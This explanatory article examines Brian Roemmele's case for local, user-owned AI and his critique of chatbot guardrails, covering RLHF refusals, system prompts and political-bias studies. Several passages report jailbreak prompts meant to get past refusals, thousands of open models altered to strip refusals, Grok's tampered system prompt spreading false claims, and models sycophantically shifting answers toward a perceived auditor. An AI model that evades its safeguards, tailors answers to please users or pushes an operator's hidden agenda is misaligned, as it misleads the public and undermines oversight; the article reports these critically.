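# Brian Roemmele's warnings about corporate and government control of AI

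## Who Brian Roemmele is and the debate he entered in 2023

Brian Roemmele is an American technologist, writer and podcaster. He argues that artificial intelligence run by a few companies or by governments endangers privacy, freedom and independent thought, and that people should own their AI and run it on machines they control. He worked in payments and then in voice computing before chatbots brought him a wider audience. He made this argument at greatest length in several interviews in May and June 2023, when the United States Congress was beginning to consider whether to regulate the companies behind chatbots.

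### Career and business interests

Accounts of Roemmele's early career come largely from short promotional profiles. Clarity, a site that connects people with business advisers, credits him with building and running payments and technology businesses and with promoting well-known musicians, but gives no company names or dates. He later focused on voice technology. HearingTracker's *The Path to Contextual Voice Assistants* introduced him as a payments expert who coined the term "VoiceFirst" for the idea that speech will become the usual way to use a computer. In 2019 he gave a keynote at what was then the Alexa Conference, for people who built products for Amazon's voice assistant. This Week in Voice's *Sweet dreams 'til sunbeams find you*, whose writer counts him as a friend, recalls that talk as "spellbinding" and describes him as well ahead of the field. In 2023, in a two-hour conversation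 with Brian Lange for Future Commerce's *AI Should Empower Your Workforce, Not Replace Them*, Roemmele called the Alexa and Siri of those years "junk".

Roemmele now publishes mainly on Read Multiplex, a website with a members-only section and a podcast. In *ReadMultiplex.com Podcast*, he calls the venture an "experiment" and warns members that their money supports the writers and does not buy a set number of articles. He publishes other material for free on the site and on X, formerly Twitter, where he has a large following.

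On 24 December 2025 he began a series there called "You Have 5000 Days", on the end of work. The 5,000 days end in 2039, by which time he expects AI and robots to have made wage labour unnecessary. Many instalments retell old science-fiction radio plays as warnings, including *With Folded Hands*, a 1950 drama in which robots protect people so thoroughly that nobody may do anything risky. In his notes on the play, Roemmele warns that if a few technology giants control the coming abundance, people could end up in a "gilded cage", and that some in government might relish such control. He still held his 2023 worry in 2026, though the series is much more optimistic overall.

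His other recent venture is the Zero-Human Company. According to the podcast episode *What if your biggest competitor had no employees?*, an AI has been its chief executive since early 2026 and directs teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Roemmele claims that a Fortune 500 client, which he does not name, bought a "business in a box" from him, a set of computers with no internet connection that run a whole department of agents. *Zero Human Companies & AI-Driven Autonomous Businesses* (DeVaul and GLaDOS, 2026), a March 2026 survey of such firms, gives some reason for caution. It found that they usually consisted of one person whose agents did the work of ten to fifteen people, and that full autonomy was still an aspiration outside narrow, low-stakes tasks. Agents have improved since then, but that does not confirm Roemmele's account of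 his company.

Roemmele has a financial interest in his argument. He sells memberships and asks listeners for donations. He told Future Commerce that he would soon offer a course in prompt engineering, which means wording requests so that a chatbot gives better answers. He also advises large corporations for what he described as high fees, and builds AI for them on computers that are never connected to the internet and have their USB ports locked. He had also pitched venture capitalists on a private AI device, which he calls an intelligence amplifier. By his account, they wanted a cloud service with a monthly subscription, and he found no backer. Partway through the interview, he remarked that Lange was now hearing his pitch. When Lange objected that it wasn't a pitch, Roemmele answered that it was the same one he had given the investors.

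More recently, Roemmele has proposed paying AI agents according to their energy efficiency and the quality of their output, in *Thermodynamic Wages in Autonomous AI Economies*, a paper he signs as chairman of the Zero-Human Company. The scheme links that pay to crypto assets through "buy-back and burn", which means buying tokens and destroying them. Holders of the remaining tokens would hope for the price to rise.

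None of this makes him wrong. If his story about the investors is accurate, he passed up an easier business because he would not put people's memories in the cloud. The companies he criticizes have at least as much at stake in the opposite view.

### Language models, and where they run

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "Lyon" a low one. The program can write a whole essay by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again.

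Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers used to calculate those probabilities. A computer works through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the right token would have scored higher. The company then trains the model further on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. This second stage turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions and refuses some of them.

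Roemmele explained next-word prediction to Future Commerce in much the same terms, but quickly moved to grander descriptions. He called the training data the corpus of human knowledge and the model a pixelated version of the part of the brain that invented language. The first description can mislead, because the model's weights hold patterns drawn from text and some passages almost word for word, but do not keep the documents as a library does. This is one reason a chatbot can produce a fluent reference to a book that does not exist.

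ChatGPT is centralized AI, meaning AI that people use through servers run by a company or government. The user's question travels over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs, and the answer is sent back. Encryption protects the question from eavesdroppers on the way, but the operator's computers ordinarily have to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the operator can keep a copy. The operator can also add its own instructions before the user's words, filter the reply, or quickly switch to a different model.

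With local AI, the weights are a file on the user's own computer or phone. A small program loads the file into memory and does all the computing on the device, without a connection. The limit is memory. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, called quantization, reduces that to about 3.5 gigabytes and shrinks a model with 13 billion weights from 26 gigabytes to 6.5, but makes the models somewhat less accurate. In 2023, Roemmele was recommending four-bit models of these two sizes. He told listeners that GPT4All, a free program for running them, would not impress anybody used to GPT-4, and compared it to the Apple I, the bare circuit board that Apple sold before it had a finished computer.

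By February 2026 an ordinary laptop could do useful work of this kind. Quah (2026), in *AI inversion*, describes putting two small models on a MacBook Air with 16 gigabytes of memory so that he could question his own papers, commentaries and recorded talks. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers so that a program could find the passages closest to a question and pass them, with the question, to a chat model. He uploaded nothing and paid no fees. He also wrote that any conclusion he drew would come only from his own past thoughts, which goes too far, since somebody else trained the chat model on other people's writing. The company that trained a model has no part in the conversation when someone runs it at home, but its choices still shape the model's weights.

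People also choose local AI for more ordinary reasons that don't depend on Roemmele's wider politics. The speakers' description of *Emacs and private AI*, a 2025 EmacsConf talk for users of the Emacs text editor, lists concerns about providers sharing or selling data, unpredictable bills, and the cloud's environmental impact.

Local AI depends on somebody publishing the weights. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself. Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked to the public soon afterwards. Roemmele told Future Commerce that there were already well over 400 "open source" models and that many of them derived from that leak. Most such models are more accurately called open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them. "Open source", strictly used, also requires open code and information about the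 training. The original LLaMA fell well short of that standard because Meta's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Much of the independence Roemmele was offering people in 2023 depended on a model that one of the largest technology companies had paid to train, which is awkward for his position.

### May 2023

In May 2023, ChatGPT was less than six months old. OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March, and a group of AI experts had answered with an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Early in May, the White House called the heads of the leading AI companies to a meeting.

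On 15 May 2023, Roemmele appeared on The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast in an episode titled *ChatGPT and the Dawn of Computerized Hyper-Intelligence*. Peterson is a Canadian psychologist whose YouTube channel then had nearly 7 million subscribers, and the newsletter This Week in Voice reported half a million views for the episode within the week. The newsletter's first takeaway was that people need local, private AI as a defence against "global, public AI", a theme Roemmele returned to throughout the two hours. On 21 May he was due on *Coast to Coast*, an American late-night radio show. At the end of June he spoke on the Infinite Loops episode *The Wisdom Keeper*, whose listed topics again included the need for locally run models.

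The day after the Peterson episode came out, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that Altman told the senators government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" models. His suggestions included a licence for the most capable ones. He had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and recorded in a clone of his own voice, then asked what would have happened if it had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender. He wanted companies to test their systems and disclose known risks before release. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for narrower rules that would govern particular uses of AI rather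 than the technology itself.

The Peterson episode came out before Altman spoke, so it was not a reply to him. Still, both men saw a handful of companies running very capable models for everybody else, and they drew nearly opposite lessons from it. Altman worried about what the models might do, which made government oversight of the companies building them a natural answer. Roemmele was concerned with who holds the models and the data that flow through them, and on that view a government is one more party to worry about. "You can try to regulate it. Good luck with that," he told Future Commerce a few weeks later, and he assured listeners that they were as qualified to judge the matter as anyone they might hand it to. He was encouraged by "We Have No Moat", a leaked memo by a Google employee, which argued that small open models were overtaking the large ones of companies like Google.

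### How far the record can be trusted

Roemmele's long interviews are the best evidence of what he thinks, and the Future Commerce interview has a full transcript. The page is undated, but he describes Apple's Journal app as upcoming and uses 29 June 2023 as an example date, which places the interview in mid-2023.

The interviews are less reliable as evidence about the world. He said that GPT-4 could take in 300 or 400 pages at a time, but its largest version then held 32,768 tokens, or about 50 pages. He was right that Claude, a rival model, could hold 100,000 tokens. He also said that the French authorities jailed and tortured the philosopher Denis Diderot for compiling the *Encyclopédie*. Diderot spent some months in prison in 1749, but chiefly for other writings, and historians record no torture. These are slips in unscripted talk and his case does not depend on them, but they are a reason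 to check any figure he gives before repeating it. His stories about corporate clients are harder to check because he leaves out the names, citing confidentiality.

The Peterson page, Infinite Loops, Clarity and the Improve the News Foundation all begin their descriptions of Roemmele with "scientist, researcher, analyst." These descriptions are probably copies of one biography, so they should count as one source on his credentials. Roemmele told Future Commerce, "I have no degrees. I have no background." He said this while describing work for trillion-dollar corporations, and he may have been joking.

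His podcast notes are free to read and run well into 2026. Some may not be his own writing, since one instalment refers to him in the third person and praises his "extensive body of work". His posts on X are dated, but he can delete them, and some articles on Read Multiplex are open only to paying members. These limits matter most when he claims to have predicted events. The same instalment presents Matt Shumer's widely read essay of early 2026, "Something Big Is Happening", as confirmation of what Roemmele had been predicting for decades. The "5000 Days" series had begun only weeks before that essay. To verify that he had made these predictions for decades, an outsider would need to see the earlier ones and their dates.

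## His case for AI that is local, private and owned by its user

Roemmele's case for private AI is easier to date than his forecasts about work, because he made most of it on Peterson's podcast in May 2023 and the rest to Future Commerce a few weeks later. The podcast transcript on the website Petersonsphere doesn't separate or name the speakers, but the context shows that some of the most quotable lines are Peterson's. Peterson said that the device would come close to "mind reading" and that people would each need an AI to protect them from "the global AI". Roemmele agreed both times, but his own argument began with a gadget.

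### An AI that has read what its owner has read

He asked Peterson to imagine an AI that had taken in everything a person had read, watched or heard since birth, and that kept doing so. He calls this an intelligence amplifier. He thinks a language model is a poor store of facts but a good "reasoning engine", and that it becomes far more useful once it has one person's context to reason about.

Fairly ordinary software turns what the owner reads and hears into text and puts it in a searchable database, like the one Quah made from his own papers. Roemmele also described training the record into the model itself, which he expected to give richer answers. But training would make it harder to keep his promise that owners could edit their memories or hide the embarrassing ones, because reliably removing one memory from a model's weights is much more difficult than deleting a passage from a database,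 which takes seconds.

He also wanted the device to monitor its owner's body. It would track heart rate, skin response, eye movements and perhaps even brain waves, along with the facial expressions of the owner and the people the owner was looking at. If the owner claimed to love something and the readings suggested otherwise, the device would detect the mismatch. It could then whisper advice, or point out in the evening that a remark had been out of character.

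When the owner dies, the amplifier becomes what Roemmele calls a wisdom keeper. Heirs can question it and hear answers in a copy of the dead person's voice, within limits the owner has set. Because nobody alive has a recording that goes back to birth, he proposed a project called Save Wisdom for people starting late. They answer a thousand questions aloud into a standalone recorder costing $30 to $60, transcribe the answers on their own computer and load them into a local model. He told Peterson that talking to the result would be "indistinguishable" from talking to the person, but he was more careful with Lange, saying that it was neither a replacement nor immortality. The more careful claim is better, because a language model that finds nothing relevant in the record can still produce a plausible answer, and the heirs cannot check it with the person who died.

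### Why he wants it off the cloud

Roemmele starts from the idea that an assistant becomes more useful as it learns more about its user, so people will keep telling it more. Events since 2023 support this. A write-up of a panel at AI Engineer (2026), an industry conference, lists medical records and home-camera footage among the things people now want to give AI. Courtney Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, quotes Sam Altman on an assistant that would record "every conversation you've ever had in your life, every book you've ever read". That assistant is almost the same as Roemmele's amplifier, except for who would hold the record.

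Whoever hosts such an assistant can read things its user would tell nobody else. Roemmele told Peterson that hosting it in the cloud would be "equivalent to invading your brain". He asked where people's prompts go, whether companies would tie them to a person's identity, and whether anyone could then use them against that person. He said this was a fair worry even if nobody involved meant any harm. He warned Lange with the example of TikTok, which mostly learns how long somebody lingers on a picture, and that is enough to keep them on the app for three hours in an evening. An AI with a lifetime of context would have far more information about its user.

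He also made a stranger version of the argument. Conscious awareness, he said, lags about half a second behind events, and in that gap a fast enough AI could calculate a person's next moves as a chess program does. "You would want that power to be yours and local," he told Peterson. Scientists still dispute what the experiments behind the half-second figure show. His case is stronger without it, because advertisers already use people's records to predict what they will do, and those predictions don't depend on a delay in awareness.

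The comparison with invading a brain goes too far for an ordinary chatbot, which receives only what a person decides to type. It fits the amplifier better, since that device would also detect a racing pulse. The argument also doesn't show that a company able to read somebody's thoughts actually reads them. A company can have strict rules about which employees may open a chat. Those rules are only partly reassuring because, as the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik explains, policies change. He cites the genetic-testing firm 23andMe as an example of how companies can use people's data in ways those people never expected.

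Roemmele concluded that the amplifier has to run on its owner's device, encrypted, with the model itself offline. Small programs would fetch what the model needed from the internet and slip it "under the door". This arrangement still reveals a little information, because any website a program consults receives the query.

### One medical question, two machines

Suppose a woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder has just found out that she is pregnant and has told nobody. She wants to know whether the drug could harm the baby, and she can ask either ChatGPT or a model that runs on her laptop.

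If she asks ChatGPT, OpenAI stores the question along with her account details and the time. The main American health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle data for them, but generally not a consumer chatbot. If she deletes the chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. If she asks the local model, the question is saved in a history file on her laptop. The company that published the weights receives nothing, because a file of weights can't send data. The app that runs the file could send data, so she has to trust it or watch its network traffic. Her backup software may also copy the history to a cloud service without her thinking about it.

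The two machines also differ in how other people can obtain the question. The technology lead at a non-profit newsroom warns, in *I think this is the most important discussion with respect to AI*, that a vendor holding someone's most personal data can receive a subpoena for it. That newsroom has banned hosted AI for reporting notes and information about sources. If the woman uses a local model, police with a warrant can still seize her laptop, and a judge in a lawsuit can order her to hand over files. But because the demand has to come to her, she will usually know about it and can hire a lawyer to fight it, whereas a company may comply without her knowing.

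A lawsuit against OpenAI has since tested this. The New York Times sued in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission, and it wanted users' chats as evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June. The order covered free and paid consumer accounts but exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. In November Wang ordered the company to give the other side 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost none of them were relevant to the case, but Stein upheld the order on 5 January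 2026.

So if the woman had asked about lithium in June 2025 and deleted the chat the same evening, OpenAI would have had to keep it anyway, because of a copyright dispute she had no part in. If she had used a local model, OpenAI would have had no chat to keep. The retention requirement is the best evidence for Roemmele's worry about where prompts go. It is weaker evidence for his fear that somebody will use prompts against the people who wrote them, because the newspaper was looking for copies of its articles and a protective order limited who could see the logs. Still, people type their own names, employers and symptoms into chats, so no company can be sure it has removed every clue to their identity.

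Roemmele told Future Commerce that intimate details don't belong in the cloud "no matter how encrypted it is". Events in Britain in early 2025 gave his view some support. Cryptography Engineering's *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K* quotes the Washington Post's report of a secret government order that required Apple to provide a "blanket capability to view fully encrypted material" in users' backups. Apple soon stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. But the best counter-example is also an Apple system, Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024. It sends a phone's harder AI requests to servers designed to keep nothing after they reply, and Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. The risk is much smaller than with an ordinary chatbot because a court can't demand logs that don't exist, but a government could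 still try to make Apple change the design.

OpenAI can change ChatGPT's answers at any time. Providers also often retire old versions of their models, as the AI researcher Colin Raffel points out in *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step*. The file on the laptop will be the same next year, which protects the user from such changes but leaves the model out of date if doctors revise their advice on lithium. Its developer has also already shaped its answers during training. Radsch reports that DeepSeek's model adjusts its answers to fit Chinese Communist Party policy, as Chinese law requires. The best open-weight models now come from China, so somebody who leaves an American cloud to escape political control may install a model that another government has influenced. That influence would matter for a question about Taiwan, though hardly for one about lithium.

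### How strong a private AI can be

This privacy is of little use if the local model gets the answer wrong. Roemmele conceded to Peterson that corporate and government AI would very likely be more powerful, then replied that "power is a relative term". He meant that a weaker AI can be more useful to its owner than a stronger one if it has that person's context and serves only them. He is probably right about tasks such as jogging a memory or keeping someone to a resolution. But his reply is a poor answer to the arms race that Peterson had just described, where the stronger side has the advantage. The local AI would be less capable than its rivals, so it would have to protect people by keeping their data out of reach. Personal context also isn't exclusive to local AI. If Altman builds the assistant he described, its users will have both the stronger model and the lifelong memory.

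At 4 bits each, 8 billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a recent phone with some memory to spare for the conversation. In *Towards local plug-and-play AI*, adlrocha recommends two models from the Chinese company Alibaba for people with better hardware. They have 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, and at 4 bits they need 13.5 and 17.5 gigabytes. The larger one is a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it runs quickly even though all 35 billion must be in memory.

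The owner's life story takes up little storage if it is only text. Someone who reads and hears 100,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, gets through 600 kilobytes a day and roughly 18 gigabytes in 80 years. Roemmele told Peterson that most people's text would fit in less than a petabyte, which is true, but a petabyte is a million gigabytes, tens of thousands of times more than the text needs. Continuous video would need something like a petabyte.

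Nearly all home computers are unable to run the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters and needs 500 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Open-weight models have been catching up with the best models, however. According to figue's *Owning your stack*, GLM 5.2 reached roughly the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in June 2026, about half a year after Opus 4.5 came out. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

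The gap is wider for models that people can run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single top-end gaming graphics card were six to twelve months behind the frontier. It cautioned that the real lag might be longer because developers may tune small models to the tests. The blog Jason vs the Noise guessed the same range in June 2026. Leading models have improved so fast in 2026 that a year's lag is large. Even so, a frontier model from 2025 could explain the known risks of lithium in pregnancy quite well, while the 4-gigabyte model on a phone is much more likely to invent something.

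Olejnik thinks local AI is still impractical for most people, and suggests a machine with at least 64 gigabytes of memory. Quah managed with 16, but he was searching his own papers, not asking for medical advice. The newsletter Augmented Mind predicts that many people will use local AI for private matters and cloud AI for the hardest problems. That sounds right, though they will have to decide each time whether a question is too private to send.

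### Theft, other people and marketers

Roemmele told Peterson that he saw no downside to the amplifier as long as it stayed in "a very protected environment". Peterson wondered whether such an environment was possible. Roemmele said that Bitcoin and blockchain already more or less provided the security. They don't provide the kind needed here. A blockchain makes records very hard to alter, but it doesn't stop somebody from breaking into a laptop.

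He dealt with theft more briefly, telling Lange, "Put it in a safe." That is decent advice for the voice recorder he was talking about, but the amplifier has to be with its owner all day. Encryption will usually protect a locked device left on a train, but malicious software on a running machine can read whatever the owner can. Local storage still has an advantage, because a thief who breaks into one laptop gets one person's secrets, while a thief who breaks into a chatbot company may get millions of people's. That is little comfort to the laptop's owner, whose whole life would be recorded on it.

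The device also raises privacy concerns for people other than its owner. Roemmele said that it would respect "social contracts of privacy" and not record people. It is hard to see how it could do that while taking in everything its owner hears and studying the faces in front of them. A husband's thousand answers will include a good deal about his wife. In California and several other states, recording a private conversation requires the consent of everyone in it.

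A local AI can also run on an office machine. delgreco (2025), in *Paradox of privacy*, argues that such an AI may be less private in practice than a distant cloud, because the people who can read the logs are colleagues who know the user. Roemmele builds local systems like this for corporations. They keep a company's secrets from OpenAI, but the employer can read what employees tell them.

His business plan weakens the privacy further. Owners would sell marketers a small, temporary view of their context through an AI agent that could cut off anyone who asked too much. Roemmele admitted to Lange that nobody can fully constrain what a language model reveals, and marketers would be paying to ask it questions. He thought this could earn a person thousands of dollars a month within three years. All American internet advertising revenue in 2023 was $225 billion, according to the Interactive Advertising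 Bureau, a trade body. That is about $56 a month for each person in the country.

### Records that no regime can edit

Blockchain is much better suited to another of Roemmele's concerns, the loss or rewriting of knowledge that "the regime at that particular moment" finds inconvenient. He cited the library of Alexandria, and wanted people to decentralize their own knowledge and store copies of it in a blockchain. Thousands of computers hold copies of Bitcoin's record. To change an old entry, even a government would have to redo an enormous amount of computation and outpace the rest of the network, which would be very difficult. A blockchain preserves lies as faithfully as the truth, but historians can compare the two if both survive.

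The same technology causes problems when it holds private memories, because an owner can't delete something embarrassing from a permanent public ledger. Encryption hides it only until somebody breaks the encryption, and Roemmele told Lange that with quantum computers "there are no secrets at that point". For long-term storage he preferred holographic crystals, which are not on sale to ordinary people. He said they would last for tens of thousands of years.

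By May and June of 2026, Roemmele's podcast notes were mostly about robots and the end of wage labour. They mention local AI only in passing, in a reference to "distributed local systems" like those of a project called Zero-Human @ Home. The project asks people to lend an old laptop, cut off from their personal files, to a network that sends it small research jobs through an encrypted connection. Its promoters call this air-gapped, but an air-gapped computer has no network connection, and these laptops receive their work over the internet. The larger change is that the lent laptop works for the Zero-Human Company, whereas the amplifier of 2023 was to work only for its owner.

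### Ownership or rights

Others who share Roemmele's fear make a legal argument for cognitive liberty, a person's right to control their own mind and keep it private. The legal scholar Nita Farahany argued for it in *The Battle for Your Brain*, published two months before the Peterson interview. She treats freedom of thought as absolute but accepts that mental privacy must sometimes give way to other interests. Radsch, who works for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warns much as Roemmele does that a few corporations are turning human thought into raw material.

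Her remedies are quite different from Roemmele's. She wants AI assistants to owe a legal duty of loyalty to the people they serve, as a lawyer does to a client. She also wants governments to ban the monitoring of people's brains and bodies without consent, and to break up firms that own the models, the cloud and the apps together. She even imagines the largest models as public utilities under democratic oversight. Roemmele distrusts governments as hosts as much as companies, so he would presumably object to that last idea.

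Each approach protects people the other doesn't. A duty of loyalty would protect someone who owns only a cheap phone and has never heard of quantization. It would also cover data that a private device can't take back, such as records held by a hospital or credit-card company. But rights depend on a state willing to enforce them, and Radsch herself accuses the American government of policing what people think. Olejnik says regulation offers little protection. A model already running on someone's laptop will keep running whatever the courts decide.

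Peterson dismissed legislation as a "red herring", but Roemmele supported a bill of digital rights and wanted it soon. "If you don't own you then somebody else does," he said when the conversation turned to people using AI to copy someone's face and voice. He needed the law on this point because a private device can't stop a stranger from cloning its owner's voice.

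## Are chatbot guardrails a form of censorship?

Roemmele also objects to cloud AI because the companies that run it decide what it may say. In 2023 he told Peterson that "safety" was an "orwellian term" that some companies used for controlling a model's outputs and perhaps its inputs. He told Lange that companies were "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" by stopping models from saying hurtful things, because this made the models more generic and so less useful. He was especially annoyed that ChatGPT kept reminding him it was only a language model. He guessed that a regulator had frightened OpenAI into adding the reminder, but offered no evidence. He also wrote prompts meant to get past refusals, and named one of them after Diderot.

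An essay in Time in early 2024 gave a good example of what such caution can suppress. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both called the comedian Lenny Bruce groundbreaking, then refused to give examples of the material that made him so. New York had convicted Bruce of obscenity in 1964 but had already pardoned him in 2003. The essay still accepted that AI should not provide blueprints for chemical or biological weapons.

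Roemmele would have allowed much more. He told Lange that anything on the open web was "already out there" and that trying to stop a model from repeating it was ridiculous. That argument works for a comedy routine, which a search engine can find whole, but less well for a dangerous project whose pieces are scattered across hundreds of pages, because a chatbot can assemble them, correct the user's mistakes and answer follow-up questions.

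He also argued that a model can't recognize good unless it has seen bad, and compared the model to a child. He is right that a model needs to have read scam emails to spot them. But its developer can still train it not to write them.

### How a model learns to refuse

When Peterson asked who was putting the refusals into ChatGPT, Roemmele said he knew that they came from a filter. He said they could not be in the model's hidden layers, the layers of calculation between input and output. He pictured the filter as a program, not much more complicated than a spelling checker, that replaced objectionable answers with a stock phrase. Such filters exist, but most refusals don't come from them.

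*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how governments and companies can misuse safety techniques, describes three stages of control. Developers filter the training text, adjust the trained model, and then add controls that work while people use it.

Most refusals come from the second stage, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to a request, such as one for help with a bomb, and people mark which they prefer, following the company's guidelines. The company uses their choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If a refusal scores 2 and a set of bomb instructions scores 0, the probability that a rater prefers the refusal is about 88%. The company then adjusts the chatbot's weights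 to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. After enough of this training, "I can't help with that" becomes the most likely continuation of a request for a bomb, and it is produced by the same hidden layers as any other answer.

Anthropic's constitutional AI replaces many of the human ratings with written principles. The model criticizes and revises its own answers to follow them, and the company trains it on the resulting preferences. Roemmele mentioned this method to Lange as another doomed attempt at control. The method works by changing the model's weights, which he had told Peterson nobody could do.

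The third stage is closer to what Roemmele describes. Companies put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic used one to tell Claude not to volunteer political opinions. Companies also run classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block some of them. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

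The mistake matters for Roemmele's remedy. If refusals came only from a separate filtering program, anyone could avoid them by downloading the model, but downloaded models refuse too. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report on a local station's website, found more than 6,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose weights people had altered to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Nobody would need to alter the weights if they didn't produce the refusals. The figures also support his broader claim that companies can't fully control what a model will say, at least once they have published it.

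### Political slant

Roemmele worried about unnamed "editors" who would constrain or adulterate AI. The term covers a chatbot refusing to explain explosives, leaning left on the death penalty, or having its answers secretly changed by its owner. Of these, the political lean has been measured best.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. People saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average they could not tell from neutral. Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its Grok models as unbiased, had the second-highest perceived slant, after OpenAI.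 When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant and trusted the answers more. The study measured perceptions, and a correct answer can seem partisan to some people. That is less of a problem on topics like the death penalty, where people mostly disagree about values.

The companies' own tests are more flattering. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Another OpenAI model graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage and opinions stated as the chatbot's own. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That rate is low partly because most prompts aren't about politics.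 ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, so the rate allows for up to 250,000 biased answers daily.

Anthropic had AI models grade how evenly a chatbot treated the two sides in 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. In 2026 the Washington Post counted how often six chatbots gave only a left-leaning argument, and The Decoder reported the results. The two tests covered different versions of the models, but the four companies included in both ranked in the same order.

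| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Left-only answers in the Post's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4) | not included |
| DeepSeek | not included | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | not included | 50% (Arya) |

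*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern. It used 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people on answers to 200 prompts from Reddit users. Every model's default answers won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, except Grok's, which leaned different ways on different issues.

Part of chatbots' political lean seems to come from their inference about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models all leaned left by default but shifted to the right when the question came from a self-described conservative Republican. The models that had leaned furthest left shifted most.

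So the lean is real, but it is poor evidence that someone is deliberately editing the answers. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. A good deal of the lean therefore probably comes from the text and base models that developers start with. Users can also still ask for the other side. Open weights don't fix the problem either. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models were markedly less progressive than closed ones on cultural questions, but Llama 4 and DeepSeek, which are both open-weight, did badly in the table.

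Hall's worry is closer to Roemmele's. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he writes that without better ways to measure bias, technology executives are left to choose the models' ideological direction. He also warns that government demands for neutrality could become censorship.

### When an owner or a government changes the answers

Grok is the clearest case of interference. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, did not say who had made it, and started publishing its prompts. Ball and Hackemann regard the episode as a deliberate attempt to promote Musk's politics. Musk had publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked. In July xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Grok soon praised Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction.

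This is the strongest evidence for Roemmele's fear of editors. A few lines of text changed what a chatbot told the public, without any retraining, and in May users found out only because the answers were so strange. People who run a model at home write the system prompt themselves, so they would not have this problem. The July episode fits his argument less well, because it followed a loosening of restrictions. He had told Lange that AI might say "horrific things" and that people needed to grow up about it.

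It is less clear whether Musk changed Grok's politics in any lasting way. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that placed Grok with the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

Running a model locally offers much less protection against a bias its developer trained into it, such as the Communist Party line that Radsch reported in DeepSeek's answers. According to Ball and Hackemann, the Chinese regulator reportedly has companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party.

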